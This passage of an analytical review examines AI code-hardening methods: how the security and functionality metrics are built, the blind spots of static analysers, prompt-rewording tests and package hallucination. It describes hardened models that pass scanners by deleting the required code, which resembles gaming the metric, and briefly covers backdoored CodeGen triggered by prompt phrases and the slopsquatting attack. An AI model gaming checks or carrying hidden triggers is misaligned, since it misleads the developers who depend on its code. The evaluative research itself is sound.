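Constrained decoding was the exception. It clearly raised the joint score of CodeLlama and Mistral on BigCodeBench, although it lowered that of DeepSeek-Coder and StarCoder. However, Dai and colleagues chose the constraints after seeing which CWEs the analysers had found in the base model's own answers, so the constraints targeted mistakes the model was likely to make. Before running the tests, they also corrected broken indentation in most of the constrained programs from CodeLlama and Mistral, the two models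 that improved. It is hard to say how much of the gain would remain without these corrections, though a developer's editor might make them anyway.

### Partial credit for nearly working code

Secure-pass@1 treats a program that misses one test in ten like a program that contains nothing. Dai and colleagues think this is too strict, because a developer can often finish a nearly correct program in a minute or two. Their alternative, SAFE, gives partial credit:

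$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \cdot \frac{e^{c_i}-1}{e-1}$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the analysers find no flaw in program $i$ and 0 if they find one, and $c_i$ is the share of test cases it passes. A program with no flagged flaw scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.71 if it passes 80% and 0.38 if it passes half, so the exponential lowers the credit for programs that fail many tests. A program with a flagged flaw scores 0 even if it passes every test.

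PromSec looks better when measured by SAFE score. GPT-4o's score barely changed on BigCodeBench (0.479 to 0.477), and on SecCodePLT+ it rose from 0.107 to 0.123 while secure-pass@1 fell. Many of the programs that PromSec broke were apparently close to working. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on BigCodeBench still fell from 0.4445 to 0.3810, a 14% drop that the paper reports as 28%.

SAFE can give partial credit to code that doesn't work. Suppose a task asks for a function that creates some files and returns how many it made. A stub that returns the number and creates nothing could pass any test that checks only the return value, and SAFE would give it credit for that. Secure-pass@1 is harsher, but broken code is less likely to score well on it, so it is the better measure of whether a security gain is real.

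### What the scanners miss

Both joint scores still depend on static analysers. CodeQL reported almost 100% security for every model in the comparison, including the base models, which leaves almost no room for a hardening method to show a benefit. Dai and colleagues reproduced CodeQL's published results on the methods' own test scenarios, so the earlier gains did not come from running the tool incorrectly. But CodeQL finds very little on more varied tasks. It passed 98.8% of the BigCodeBench programs written by Qwen2.5-Coder hardened with SafeCoder, while Bandit passed 74.8% and Bearer 65.4%. Bearer's most common warning, with 200 instances, was for a weak or broken cryptographic algorithm.

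To see which tool was right, Dai and colleagues inspected a random sample of programs written for SecCodePLT+ by a Mistral model hardened with SVEN. They report 44 programs in the text, but the rows of their results table add up to 42. Of those 42 programs, 21 contained a real flaw. They also asked two general language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3.3-70B, to judge the code.

| Checker | Flaws found, of 21 | Clean programs flagged, of 21 |
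|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 2 | 0 |
| Bandit | 3 | 2 |
| Bearer | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 20 | 18 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 21 | 21 |

CodeQL missed 19 of the 21 flaws, or about 90%, far above the figure in the paper's introduction, which is that CodeQL can miss more than 20%. The language models instead flagged safe programs. Llama3.3-70B flagged every program, so it caught every flaw without distinguishing flawed programs from safe ones, and Qwen2.5-72B once reported that a program leaked secrets through logging when the program logged nothing. All five checkers gave the right verdict on between 50% and 57% of the sample, about as often as random guessing would.

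Combining the three analysers helps, but they still miss many flaws. Even if no two of them found the same flaw, they caught at most 14 of the 21 flawed programs, so at least seven passed all three. They also wrongly flagged between six and eight clean programs. These limits mean that between a third and a half of the programs counted as secure in this sample were not. The sample is small and covers one method on one model, so it can't show whether the errors favour hardened models over base models. But the errors are a good reason to treat every secure-pass@1 score in the study as approximate.

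Some of the labels are also debatable. One flaw that CodeQL missed, which Dai and colleagues classify as command injection, was in a function that passes a script's filename to `bash`. But the task required running a backup script supplied by the caller. A solution could refuse scripts outside an approved folder, but the task doesn't mention one. When a checker flags something the task requires, no program can both complete the task and pass the check.

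### Security by deletion

Many hardened programs did leave the work undone. Dai and colleagues give the example of a task that asks for a number of text files, each containing a random digit. DeepSeek-Coder wrote a working solution, which the study counts as vulnerable because the caller could supply a path outside the intended directory (CWE-22). With constrained decoding, the model kept the imports, the function's first line and its return value, and wrote nothing to create any files. The equivalent for the username handler would be this:

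```python
@app.route('/user')
def user_info():
    username = request.args.get('username')
    return ''
```

No scanner can find command injection here, because the program runs no command.

To find out how common this was, Dai and colleagues read all 183 cases in which DeepSeek-Coder had written a working but insecure program for a BigCodeBench task and the hardened version then wrote a clean but broken one. They sorted these cases by cause. The last column below counts different cases, in which the base model's program was already secure and working and the hardened model's was clean but broken. The study reports these as percentages, which correspond to 222 programs in total.

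| | Insecure program became clean but broken (of 146) | Cause was removed code | Secure program broke (of 222) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 | 75% | 132 |
| SafeCoder | 20 | 60% | 63 |
| Constrained decoding | 31 | 68% | 88 |
| PromSec | 63 | 92% | 155 |

Under every method, most of the inspected failures came from removed code. Among the rest, SVEN and constrained decoding sometimes produced junk, such as the word "task" repeated many times, and a few answers were unrelated to the request. In five of SafeCoder's 20 cases, the analysers had missed a flaw that was still there, so the hardened program was both broken and insecure.

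The last column is more damaging to the methods, and Dai and colleagues did not inspect those cases by hand. SVEN broke 132 of the 222 working programs in which the analysers found no flaws, and made another three insecure. Even if it had properly repaired all 77 of the flawed programs that it did not turn into clean but broken ones, it would have lost more good programs than it gained, unless it also solved many tasks that the base model had failed. The pattern extends beyond DeepSeek-Coder. SafeCoder broke about 73% of CodeLlama's secure and working BigCodeBench programs and 84% of Mistral's. However, some percentages elsewhere in the results are based on very few programs. Constrained decoding turned 80% of StarCoder's working but insecure programs into clean but broken ones, which probably means four out of five.

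Hardening also introduced flaws into secure code. One task was to copy a spreadsheet to a new file and return its contents. Qwen2.5-Coder did this safely with a data-handling library, but under constrained decoding it inserted both filenames into a string and passed it to the operating system's shell, the same mistake as in the original username handler. On average, 4.1% of secure programs became insecure on BigCodeBench and 6.9% on SecCodePLT+, according to Dai and colleagues. PromSec did worst on programs that had been both secure and working. Of 41 such programs from DeepSeek-Coder on SecCodePLT+, ten became insecure while still passing their tests.

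These failures are new, not inherited, because the base model succeeded at all of these tasks. Some may be due only to random sampling, and the study did not run the base model a second time for comparison. But random variation would fix about as many programs as it broke, whereas overall pass rates fell for most methods.

### The audit's joint results

Tessa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different tests. Besides rewording prompts, they ran SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec on unaltered tasks from CodeSecEval, a Python benchmark whose unit tests check function and security together. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the two trained methods, they used 67 prompts and requested ten programs for each. All percentages below are shares of the programs requested, so an empty answer or a refusal counts against the method.

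| | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Produced any code | 79.4% | 73.4% | 100% |
| CodeQL finds nothing | 66.3% | 64.8% | 98.5% |
| Bandit finds nothing | 61.2% | 54.6% | 80.7% |
| GPT-4o judges it secure | 7.0% | 10.1% | 20.6% |
| Passes the unit tests | 5.8% | 3.0% | 13.3% |
| Does not run correctly | 46.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |
| "Consensus" of all checks | 7.0% | 10.2% | 15.5% |

CodeQL's figures are 7 to 22 times higher than those from the unit tests. Tessa and colleagues say in the abstract that 37% to 60% of the "secure" outputs do not work, but those are shares of all the expected outputs. As a share of the outputs that CodeQL passed, the figure is higher for SVEN and SafeCoder and about the same for PromSec. CodeQL flagged 13.1% of SVEN's expected outputs, so even if none of those worked, at least about half of the programs that CodeQL passed did not run correctly. The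 same reasoning gives a minimum of about 44% for SafeCoder and 59% for PromSec.

The last row contains an error. Tessa and colleagues define consensus as passing CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o's review and the unit tests, so the consensus rate can't be higher than the unit-test rate, yet it is for all three methods. For SVEN and SafeCoder, the consensus figures match GPT-4o's verdicts almost exactly, which suggests that the calculation left out the unit tests. The true consensus rate is at most 5.8% for SVEN, 3.0% for SafeCoder and 13.3% for PromSec. The error makes the methods look better than they are, so correcting it strengthens the audit's conclusion that scanners overrate them.

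The audit can't show that hardening caused the failures, because its joint test doesn't include a base model. SafeCoder's 3.0% would be a large drop if plain CodeLlama-7B scored 15% on the same tasks, but no drop if it scored 3%. Models without hardening can also do badly on joint tests. *DualGauge* (2025) tested ten such models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on 307 prompts in Python, C++ and JavaScript. None reached 15% secure-pass@1 in any language, and neither larger models nor extended thinking reliably helped. Its tasks differ from the audit's, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

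Some of the failures the audit reports also come from the tests. One task gives the model a function with the instruction to decode a login token and load it with `cPickle`, a Python module that can run an attacker's code if the token is malicious. The unit test supplies a token in JSON, which `cPickle` can't read, so a model passes only if it ignores the instruction. In another case, PromSec wrote a good program to generate an encryption key but left out the required function name, so the test couldn't call it, though a developer could fix that in seconds. Other failures were real. In one, PromSec treated a web request as a dictionary, which made the function crash, and no analyser flagged the error. A base model would face the same faulty tests, so a comparison with one would have removed much of this uncertainty.

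### The case that function survives

The developers of these methods did check whether the code still worked, and their results look quite different. HumanEval scores fell by only about two points for SVEN on CodeGen-2.7B and one for SafeCoder on CodeLlama. The SVEN-hardened CodeGen was a little less likely to succeed on each attempt, but with 100 attempts per problem it solved 41.0% of HumanEval, against 41.6% for the base model. PromSec's repaired programs had a graph similarity of 0.89 to the originals, and all 20 that Nazzal and colleagues ran on random inputs behaved as before.

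Dai and colleagues may also have tested SVEN under unfavourable conditions. He and Vechev released prefixes for CodeGen, InCoder and SantaCoder, and each prefix works only with the model it was trained for. The comparison includes none of those models, so Dai and colleagues must have used new prefixes. He and Vechev had found that the method needs carefully balanced loss weights, and poorly chosen weights could explain much of the damage.

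This defence doesn't work for SafeCoder, because its developers had themselves tested it on CodeLlama and Mistral, the two models on which it broke the largest shares of secure and working BigCodeBench programs. The difference in tasks more likely explains the conflicting results. HumanEval consists of simple exercises that almost never involve a security risk, so hardening should change little in how a model answers them. The tasks that Dai and colleagues quote create files, run scripts and copy spreadsheets, which is where hardening should have an effect. Similar graphs don't show that PromSec's programs still work, because one wrong attribute can crash a program without changing the shape of its graph. The HumanEval results are good evidence that hardened models keep their general programming ability, but weak evidence that they still write working code for tasks with a security risk.

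### Shortcut, gamed metric or lost ability

A hardened model that deletes the risky part of a program instead of repairing it may have learned a shortcut. In the training pairs, certain calls appear in the flawed programs and disappear from the fixed ones, so the model may have learned to treat code without those calls as secure. If so, it should also drop safe uses of the same calls, such as `check_output(['id', username])`, and do no harm on tasks that never needed them. Nobody has run that comparison. But deletion alone isn't evidence of shortcut learning, because constrained decoding, which involves no training, removed code in about two-thirds of the inspected cases. When the decoder can't write the phrase it would normally use, the most probable remaining text may be the end of the function.

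For PromSec, gaming the metric is a better description. Its loop stops when Bandit's count reaches zero, and an empty function achieves that faster than a careful repair. PromSec does penalise changes in function, but it estimates them from graphs and never runs the tests. If it is gaming the metric, deletion should be most common when a scanner guides the process, and PromSec's 92% is the highest figure. Bandit's scores should also improve more than those of a scanner outside the loop, but the evidence for this is mixed. On SecCodePLT+, PromSec improved the Bandit scores of code from DeepSeek-Coder and Mistral but worsened their Bearer scores. With GPT-4o on BigCodeBench, the Bandit scores worsened and the Bearer scores improved. SVEN and SafeCoder do not use a scanner during training, so they can't game one in this sense, although reinforcement learning that uses a scanner's results as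 its reward could bring the same problem into training.

If hardening had instead damaged the model's ability to program, it should also break code that was never insecure, and SVEN did this. It turned 59% of DeepSeek-Coder's secure and working programs into clean but broken ones, compared with 47% of its working but insecure programs. (The second figure excludes programs that broke and kept their flaw, so the two are not perfectly comparable.) Repeated words and unfinished functions also look more like damage than like a strategy. SVEN's losses on HumanEval are small, so the damage is probably narrower than programming as a whole. Loss of ability seems the best explanation for SVEN's failures, but the evidence comes from broken programs that no one has inspected.

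If the gaming explanation is right, a method that checks both function and security while it works should delete less code. SecGent, the method proposed in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, comes close to testing this. It looks up the CWE entries most relevant to a task and has the model write one functional test and one security test before writing any code. It then accepts a repair only if the result improves on one test without getting worse on the other. The final score comes from separate CWEval tests that the method cannot access.

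One CWEval task is to store a user's values in a web response header. When prompted directly, Qwen3-Coder-30B stored them unchecked, so an attacker could add header lines. When given the relevant CWE entries but no tests, it usually rejected legitimate lists of languages. This is a milder form of deletion, because the code becomes secure by refusing valid input. With SecGent, the model rejected only the line-break characters that make the attack possible, and four of its five programs passed both the security and functionality checks.

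Across four open-weight models, SecGent's secure-and-working rate was on average 15.5% higher than that of the version with CWE entries alone, and both security and function improved. Repairs guided by the tests contributed up to 6.7%, mostly by restoring function. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model than any in the earlier comparisons, the rate reached 92.1%. These are the developers' own results on 119 CWEval tasks, which are organised by CWE and so suit a method that searches the CWE catalogue. Still, the trade-off between security and function appears to depend on how a method works, and SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec never ran functional tests on the code they were hardening.

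## Have hardened models learned security or only its surface signs?

Hardened models have learned something that carries over to unfamiliar tasks, but it helps less with types of weakness that were absent from training. It is less clear whether they respond to what makes a program secure or only to how secure programs usually look. Tessa and colleagues think they respond mostly to appearance, because SVEN and SafeCoder write less secure code when someone rewords the comments in the prompt. However, most of these drops in security are small, and an unhardened model might have shown similar ones.

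### How a shortcut could form

SVEN's training data include a Python function that prepares a user's text for a web page. The flawed version passes the text directly to a Markdown converter, so a visitor can plant a script that runs in other people's browsers (cross-site scripting, CWE-79). The fix only wraps the text in a call to `markupsafe.escape`, which replaces characters such as `<` with harmless codes. He and Vechev mask repaired programs character by character, so the security terms of the loss act only on `markupsafe.escape(` and its closing bracket.

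The added call matters because the code around it takes in untrusted text and produces output that a browser displays. But the loss would reward the same characters just as much if the text came from the site's owner. A model can reduce the loss by learning to follow untrusted data through a program, or by learning that secure code contains names like `escape`. Even the fixed version may not be fully secure, because some Markdown converters would produce a working link from `[click](javascript:alert(1))`, which contains none of the characters that `escape` replaces.

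Two versions of the username handler show how appearance and security can come apart. This one calls a protective function to no effect:

```python
@app.route('/user')
def user_info():
    username = request.args.get('username')
    shlex.quote(username)
    return subprocess.check_output('id ' + username, shell=True)
```

`shlex.quote` returns a safely quoted copy of the username and leaves the original as it was. The handler discards the copy, so the semicolon attack still works. The next version has no protective function at all:

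```python
@app.route('/user')
def user_info():
    username = request.args.get('username')
    if username not in ('alice', 'bob'):
        return 'No such user', 404
    return subprocess.check_output('id ' + username, shell=True)
```

The version with the list of names still joins strings and starts a shell, but only two fixed names can reach the shell. A model that follows the data should choose this version, while a model that relies on function names should choose the one with `shlex.quote`. Neither He and Vechev nor the audit tested hardened models on such pairs.

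SVEN's output suggests that it learned more than a few names. When asked to read text into newly allocated memory, plain CodeGen often used the memory without checking that the allocation had succeeded. The hardened model usually added that check, and in one program it also checked that the reading had succeeded. When asked to look up an item in an array, plain CodeGen often checked only that the index was not too high, while the hardened model almost always checked that it was not negative either. He and Vechev chose these examples, and both checks are common idioms, but they are the right checks for the data involved.

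### Rewording the comments

For SVEN and SafeCoder, the audit had GPT-4o rewrite only the comments in each prompt. With the original prompts, CodeGen-2.7B hardened with SVEN had a security rate of 93.7% according to CodeQL. Cue inversion lowered this by 13.1 points, and turning the comment into a student's informal question lowered it by about 9. CodeLlama-7B hardened with SafeCoder started at 89.0% and lost 8.4 and 2.7 points from the same two changes. Deleting all but one comment lowered SafeCoder's rate by only 2.2 points, so it doesn't need much documentation to write secure code. GPT-4o wrote only one rewording of each prompt, so drops of two or three points could depend on how it phrased a few of them.

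The informal version often changes more than the tone. In the username handler prompt, for example, the original request is for a command that gets the user's information. The student asks how to "use Python's subprocess module to run a shell command" that does this, and the flawed handler is a natural answer. This was deliberate, because Tessa and colleagues had instructed GPT-4o to "explicitly or implicitly request behaviour that would lead to this vulnerability". In their position paper, they call the two prompts semantically equivalent, which is hard to accept, but they also describe SafeCoder's 2.7-point drop as minor sensitivity. The drop is surprisingly small given what the student asks for.

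Cue inversion changes the request too. GPT-4o first added comments about avoiding the flaw and then negated them, so a prompt that may not have mentioned security now includes advice to leave out a protection. A model that writes insecure code in response may be following that advice. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the security rate for SVEN's vulnerable prefix, which steers the model towards flawed code, rose from 35.2% to 46.3% under cue inversion. The gap between SVEN's secure and vulnerable prefixes narrowed from 58.5 points to 34.3. The new comments seem to weaken SVEN's control in both directions, possibly because they still mention security. One example in the audit contains advice to skip a check, followed by a warning that this is a serious risk.

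PromSec's security rate rose under all nine perturbations, from 88% to between 90% and 98%. The largest gain came from inserting 200 lines of unused functions. The audit's conclusion still lists dead code among the attacks that degrade security, though it was tested only on PromSec. Tessa and colleagues suggest that messier input triggers more rounds of repair, giving PromSec more chances to remove flaws. That fits how PromSec works, but they don't report the number of rounds.

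These results have other possible explanations. All nine comparisons use the same baseline, which has only one program per prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the model's output varies, that baseline could be low by chance, which would make every perturbation look helpful. In one test, the added comments identified the code's flaws by CWE number, which is closer to a bug report than an attack. Bandit also stops the loop and supplies the score, so a rate of 98% mainly means that the loop nearly always finished.

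### When the reworded tasks have tests

Tessa and colleagues repeated cue inversion and informal rewording on the CodeSecEval tasks, and their two joint scores gave conflicting results. All figures are percentages of the programs requested.

| | Consensus, original | Consensus, inverted | Consensus, informal | Unit tests, original | Unit tests, inverted | Unit tests, informal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
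| SVEN | 7.0 | 9.3 | 3.4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| SafeCoder | 10.2 | 9.4 | 4.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| PromSec | 15.5 | 17.6 | 15.2 | 13.3 | 3.1 | 4.8 |

Under cue inversion, the consensus rates barely change, and two of them rise, but the unit-test rates of SVEN and PromSec fall by more than three-quarters. The unit-test rates are the better guide because the consensus rates appear to exclude unit-test results.

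However, some of the altered prompts lost information that a program needs to pass the tests. One task is to read a login token from a header called `AuthToken` and decode it from base64, which represents data as plain text. After cue inversion, the comments no longer named the header or asked for decoding, and base64 appeared only in an import line. SafeCoder's program looked for a header called `__serialized__` and crashed. After informal rewording, SVEN's program looked for one called `Authorization`. A human programmer would also have had to guess. If other prompts lost details in the same way, part of the fall in the unit-test rates comes from missing instructions.

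The rates also depend on how often a model produces a program, because the audit counts empty answers as failures. SafeCoder produced 73.4% of the expected programs with the original prompts but only 45.7% after informal rewording. The share of expected programs that passed CodeQL fell from 64.8% to 37.3%, and Tessa and colleagues cite the low figure as evidence that the model relies heavily on specific phrasing. Most of that fall comes from missing output. The next table divides each rate by the share of programs that the model produced.

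| Share of programs produced | Original | Cue inversion | Informal rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN: CodeQL finds nothing | 83.5% | 96.8% | 89.4% |
| SVEN: Bandit finds nothing | 77.1% | 78.7% | 74.4% |
| SVEN: passes the unit tests | 7.3% | 2.1% | 3.8% |
| SafeCoder: CodeQL finds nothing | 88.3% | 92.3% | 81.6% |
| SafeCoder: Bandit finds nothing | 74.4% | 73.7% | 80.1% |
| SafeCoder: passes the unit tests | 4.1% | 3.6% | 2.8% |

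After this correction, informal rewording lowers SafeCoder's security rate on CodeQL by about 7 points instead of 27. Cue inversion, which lowered CodeQL's security rates on the methods' own scenarios, raises them here for both methods. Bandit's scores hardly change under cue inversion, and SafeCoder's Bandit score improves after informal rewording. The corrected rates have their own bias, because a model may return nothing on exactly the tasks it would have got wrong. But on this benchmark, the wording clearly had more effect on whether the models wrote working code than on how often the scanners found flaws in it.

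### The missing base model

The audit did not test any unhardened model with the altered comments. Plain CodeGen appears only in a table of HumanEval scores with the original prompts, so there is no baseline for the drops in SVEN and SafeCoder. SVEN kept its whole gain of about 35 points if the inverted comments would hurt plain CodeGen-2.7B equally, but the gain shrank to about 22 points if they would have no effect on the plain model.

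He and Vechev tested SVEN and its base model, CodeGen, under the same prompt changes, but on only one task, unsubscribing an email address from a database. They borrowed the changes, which affected comments and code, from an earlier study of GitHub Copilot. CodeGen's security rate fluctuated across versions of the prompt. SVEN's rate was 100% on every version with the secure prefix and never exceeded 1.6% with the vulnerable prefix. For this task, hardening removed the sensitivity to prompt changes. But the flaw was SQL injection, which accounts for a quarter of SVEN's training programs, and a model already close to 100% has little room to vary. The changes also did not come from a rewriter instructed to provoke a flaw.

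Ordinary models are sensitive to wording too. In *The Language of Security*, Cicalese, Della Porta and colleagues (2026) used a parser to delete one phrase or clause at a time from 150 programming prompts that contained no explicit security advice. They gave the shortened prompts to three unhardened open models, Qwen2.5-32B, Phi-4 and Athene-V2-72B. Most deletions made little difference. In Python, where the effects were largest, the share of programs that CodeQL flagged rose from 40.7% to 45.5% for Qwen, from 38.0% to 45.2% for Phi-4 and from 37.3% to 39.1% for Athene. (The paper's text describes a fall, but its table shows a rise.) These changes are about as large as the losses that informal rewording caused in hardened models. But with only 150 unedited programs for each model, differences of this size could be due to chance.

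A few kinds of deletion looked much more harmful. When the deleted phrase came from a prompt's sixth sentence, CodeQL flagged every Python program from Qwen and Phi-4. Cicalese and colleagues infer that the later parts of a prompt contain conditions that keep the code secure. But they compared these programs with the rest of the dataset, not with programs generated from the same prompts before the deletion. Only long prompts have a sixth sentence, and long prompts may describe riskier tasks.

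Deletions can also change a prompt's meaning. If a prompt loses the words "only if the user is logged in", a program without that check correctly follows the remaining text. The study is good evidence that ordinary models respond to small changes in a prompt, but neither it nor the audit can separate the effect of wording from that of meaning.

### Weaknesses absent from training

SVEN improved on flaws outside its training data, though less than on those it trained on. It gained about 24 points on four new CWEs and 8 on another thirteen, compared with 33 on the nine in its training data. If it had learned only which function goes with which flaw, it should have gained nothing on the new CWEs. The vulnerable prefix also had a weaker effect on new CWEs. The gap between the two prefixes fell from 55.5 points on the trained CWEs to 32.4 on the four new ones and 12.5 on the other thirteen.

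These averages combine very different results. Among the four new CWEs, SVEN clearly helped with a memory error, unsafe deserialisation (rebuilding objects from data that an attacker may have written) and hard-coded passwords. It did little in most other scenarios, and in one about file permissions the security rate fell by 19.9 points. Among the thirteen CWEs, only five of 17 scenarios showed a clear gain. The memory error is not really new, because its CWE is the parent category of two in the training data. Unsafe deserialisation and hard-coded passwords are not closely related to any CWE in that data, so those gains are better evidence that SVEN learned something general.

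A hardened model can generalise to new weaknesses and still be relying on a shortcut. The base model has seen safe and unsafe ways of doing many things, and programmers often mark the safe one in its name, as with Python's `yaml.safe_load`. A preference for cautious-looking code would carry over to new weaknesses, but it would fail wherever the safe and unsafe options look alike. SafeCoder generalised less well than SVEN, with a clear gain on new CWEs for only one of four models.

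More training data did not remove the unevenness. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) hardened eight models of one to 16 billion parameters with seven methods that train only a small number of parameters. They used about 140,000 Python programs, which they had checked with three scanners and repaired where necessary. The best method was prompt tuning, which learns a few vectors to place before the prompt. Prompt tuning and the closely related prefix tuning cut command injection and SQL injection by about 92%. Prompt tuning hardly reduced hard-coded passwords. It also hardly reduced path traversal, a flaw that lets a visitor read files outside the intended folder, even though Lee and colleagues had removed such flaws from the training data.

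They conclude that such methods can correct flaws with a recognisable syntax but not flaws that depend on context. The evidence for this division, which would support the shortcut reading, is mixed. Hard-coded passwords don't fit it well, because they are among the most visible flaws and scanners find them by matching patterns. Path traversal was less common than injection in the code that Lee and colleagues started from, so the models may have seen fewer examples of how to avoid it. SVEN also did well on both flaws. It brought one path traversal scenario to nearly 100%, usually by calling `safe_join`, which rejects paths outside the folder, and it improved two scenarios with hard-coded passwords without training on that CWE.

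Another result from Lee and colleagues casts more doubt on what the tuning taught. At a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token, the prompt-tuned model wrote a smaller share of secure, compiling programs than the base model in six of eight cases. It was ahead in all eight only at temperatures of 0.4 and above. If tuning had made secure code the model's most probable output, it should have helped at zero as well. SVEN fits that expectation better, since He and Vechev found that its secure prefix worked better at lower temperatures. The figures from Lee and colleagues need some caution, though. Averaged over all temperatures, their table of results by temperature shows a gain of about 9 points from prompt tuning on the largest model, while their main table shows nearly 14 for what should be the same programs.

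They also tested tuning on a copy of CodeGen-6B with planted backdoors, which make the model write flawed code when a function's description contains certain phrases. Prompt tuning reduced the triggered flaws from 19 in 36 attempts to 7. But triggered SQL injections rose from three in nine attempts to four, even though tuning had nearly eliminated this flaw elsewhere. Nine attempts are very few, but the result is what one would expect if a familiar cue in the prompt can override the learned preference for safe queries.

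None of these tests covers a programming language absent from training. Lee and colleagues raised the share of CodeLlama-7B's Java programs that were secure and compiled from 51.9% to 56.6%, but only after fine-tuning the model on Java code. SVEN's tests used Python and C/C++, the languages of its training data.

### Detectors that score well for the wrong reasons

The best evidence that models can learn surface signs of security comes from vulnerability detectors, which read a function and predict whether it is flawed. He and Vechev describe their own task as the reverse of detection. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2024), Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme tested six detectors on altered test data. The detectors relied heavily on features unrelated to the flaws, and they couldn't tell vulnerable functions from their patched versions.

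Researchers usually test whether a model can tell that a function is vulnerable from the function's code alone. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2025) examined functions from the most popular datasets and found that in almost all cases, nobody could decide this without seeing the code that calls the function. Yet a classifier given only the number of times each word occurred in a function still achieved high scores. Since the functions didn't contain enough information to judge the flaw, those scores must have come from accidental patterns in the data.

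He and Vechev also train SVEN on single functions, which can leave out the context needed to judge security. In the Markdown example, nothing inside the function shows whether its text comes from a stranger. Some of SVEN's training functions come from Big-Vul, which researchers often use to train detectors. But SVEN trains on paired vulnerable and fixed versions of the same function, which removes many of the accidental differences that a detector could exploit. The detectors in the 2024 study failed to tell such pairs apart. Their failure shows that models can do well on security datasets by using shortcuts, but it doesn't show that SVEN learned to use them.

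### Shortcut or sensitivity to wording

The audit's rewording tests aren't well suited to finding the shortcut that Tessa and colleagues suspect. The two programs in a training pair usually share their comments, so a model might wrongly rely on the form of the code itself. A model that chooses functions by name could pass every rewording test, while one that follows the data correctly could still leave out a check by following an instruction in a comment. Sensitivity to wording, which ordinary models also have, and possibly obedience therefore better explain the drops under cue inversion. The explanation that Tessa and colleagues prefer doesn't fit PromSec in any case, because PromSec doesn't train the language model.

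The weak results on new CWEs fit the shortcut reading better, but they also fit the possibility that the models understand some weaknesses and not others. A programmer may understand SQL injection and still know nothing about the dangers of XML parsers. A model with such narrow knowledge should still handle a familiar weakness correctly when the code looks misleading, as in the two handlers above, while a model that relies on a shortcut should fail.

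## Do hardened models still invent packages and functions?

Hardened models probably still invent packages and functions, but apparently no published study has counted them before and after hardening. The evidence comes from ordinary models, which invent package names often enough for attackers to exploit.

### From an invented name to an attack

Suppose a hardened model repairs the username handler like this:

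```python
from safe_username import clean

@app.route('/user')
def user_info():
    username = clean(request.args.get('username'))
    return subprocess.check_output(['id', username])
```

The command no longer goes through a shell, and `clean` might also handle the hyphen problem. But suppose the model invented the package `safe_username`. The program stops at its first line, so the developer runs `pip install safe_username`, which looks for the name on PyPI, the public registry of Python packages. If nobody has registered the name, the installation simply fails. If an attacker has registered it, the attacker's code can run on the developer's machine during installation.

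An attacker can find invented package names by asking the same models ordinary programming questions and noting which suggested packages don't exist. The attacker can then register those names for free, and neither PyPI nor npm, the main JavaScript registry, reviews first-time uploads. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with naming this attack slopsquatting. *PackMonitor* (2026) points out that a coding agent may install the package itself and so run the attacker's code in its own environment.

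A scanner that reads only the generated code will pass this handler because the import is valid Python, the shell call is gone, and any malicious code is in the registry. Tools such as `npm audit` check a program's packages only for known vulnerabilities, and none are recorded for a package that doesn't exist. A functional test would catch the handler because it crashes, but only until an attacker publishes a package with a working `clean` function.

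An invented function in a real package, such as `subprocess.escape`, is less dangerous than an invented package, because an outsider can't add a function to Python's standard library. The secure-and-working rate counts the resulting crash as a failure, but it doesn't separate invented functions from other bugs.

### How often ordinary models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, made the first large measurement of how often models invent packages. They generated 576,000 Python and JavaScript samples with 16 models, none of them hardened, and asked the models which packages the code needed. On average, commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they named, and open models invented 21.7%. The researchers then took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. Of the invented names, 43% came back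 every time and 39% never did. Restricting the sampler to more probable tokens did not reduce the inventions, which suggests that an invented name is often the model's most probable answer.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. The paper's November version replaces the earlier figures, which relied on old package lists and counted some correct import statements as inventions. When every candidate name was checked against the live registries, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.63% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open-weight model of the five, invented 4.80%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had closed, at least for this model.

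Churilov concludes that the newer models are about level with the best commercial models of 2024, but the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked each model to list packages. Li and Gao (2025), in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, found that models invent many more names when explicitly asked for package recommendations. The newer models might therefore have done worse under the 2024 method.

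All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of four companies' models, although registry rules block some of the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware, which the registries have since removed.

Of 2,282 package names that models invented, 25 had been registered about six months later. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. This is close to a documented attack, but Churilov can't tell whether the attacker chose the name because models suggest it, and doesn't report any victims. Spracklen and colleagues cite an earlier demonstration in which someone published a package under an invented name. People downloaded it, and other projects came to depend on it.

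Small models that developers run on their own computers may do worse. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B 300 handwritten Python requests and checked the package names in its answers. After one retry, 28.7% of the requests still had no acceptable answer. The failure rate was zero for data engineering tasks and 73% for one group of prompts designed to make the model invent package names.

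These figures aren't comparable with the others, because half of the flagged names exist on PyPI but a classifier judged them suspicious. Of those 90 flags, 54 were for `pil`, `faiss` and four other names that programs correctly use to import well-known libraries (Pillow, for example, is imported as `PIL`). So some of the supposed inventions may have been correct code.

Larger models still seem to invent packages when a request has no correct answer. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models, ranging from 7 billion to 671 billion parameters, on such requests. Models in every size group invented npm and Rust packages at rates of 85% or more.

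### What is known about hardened models

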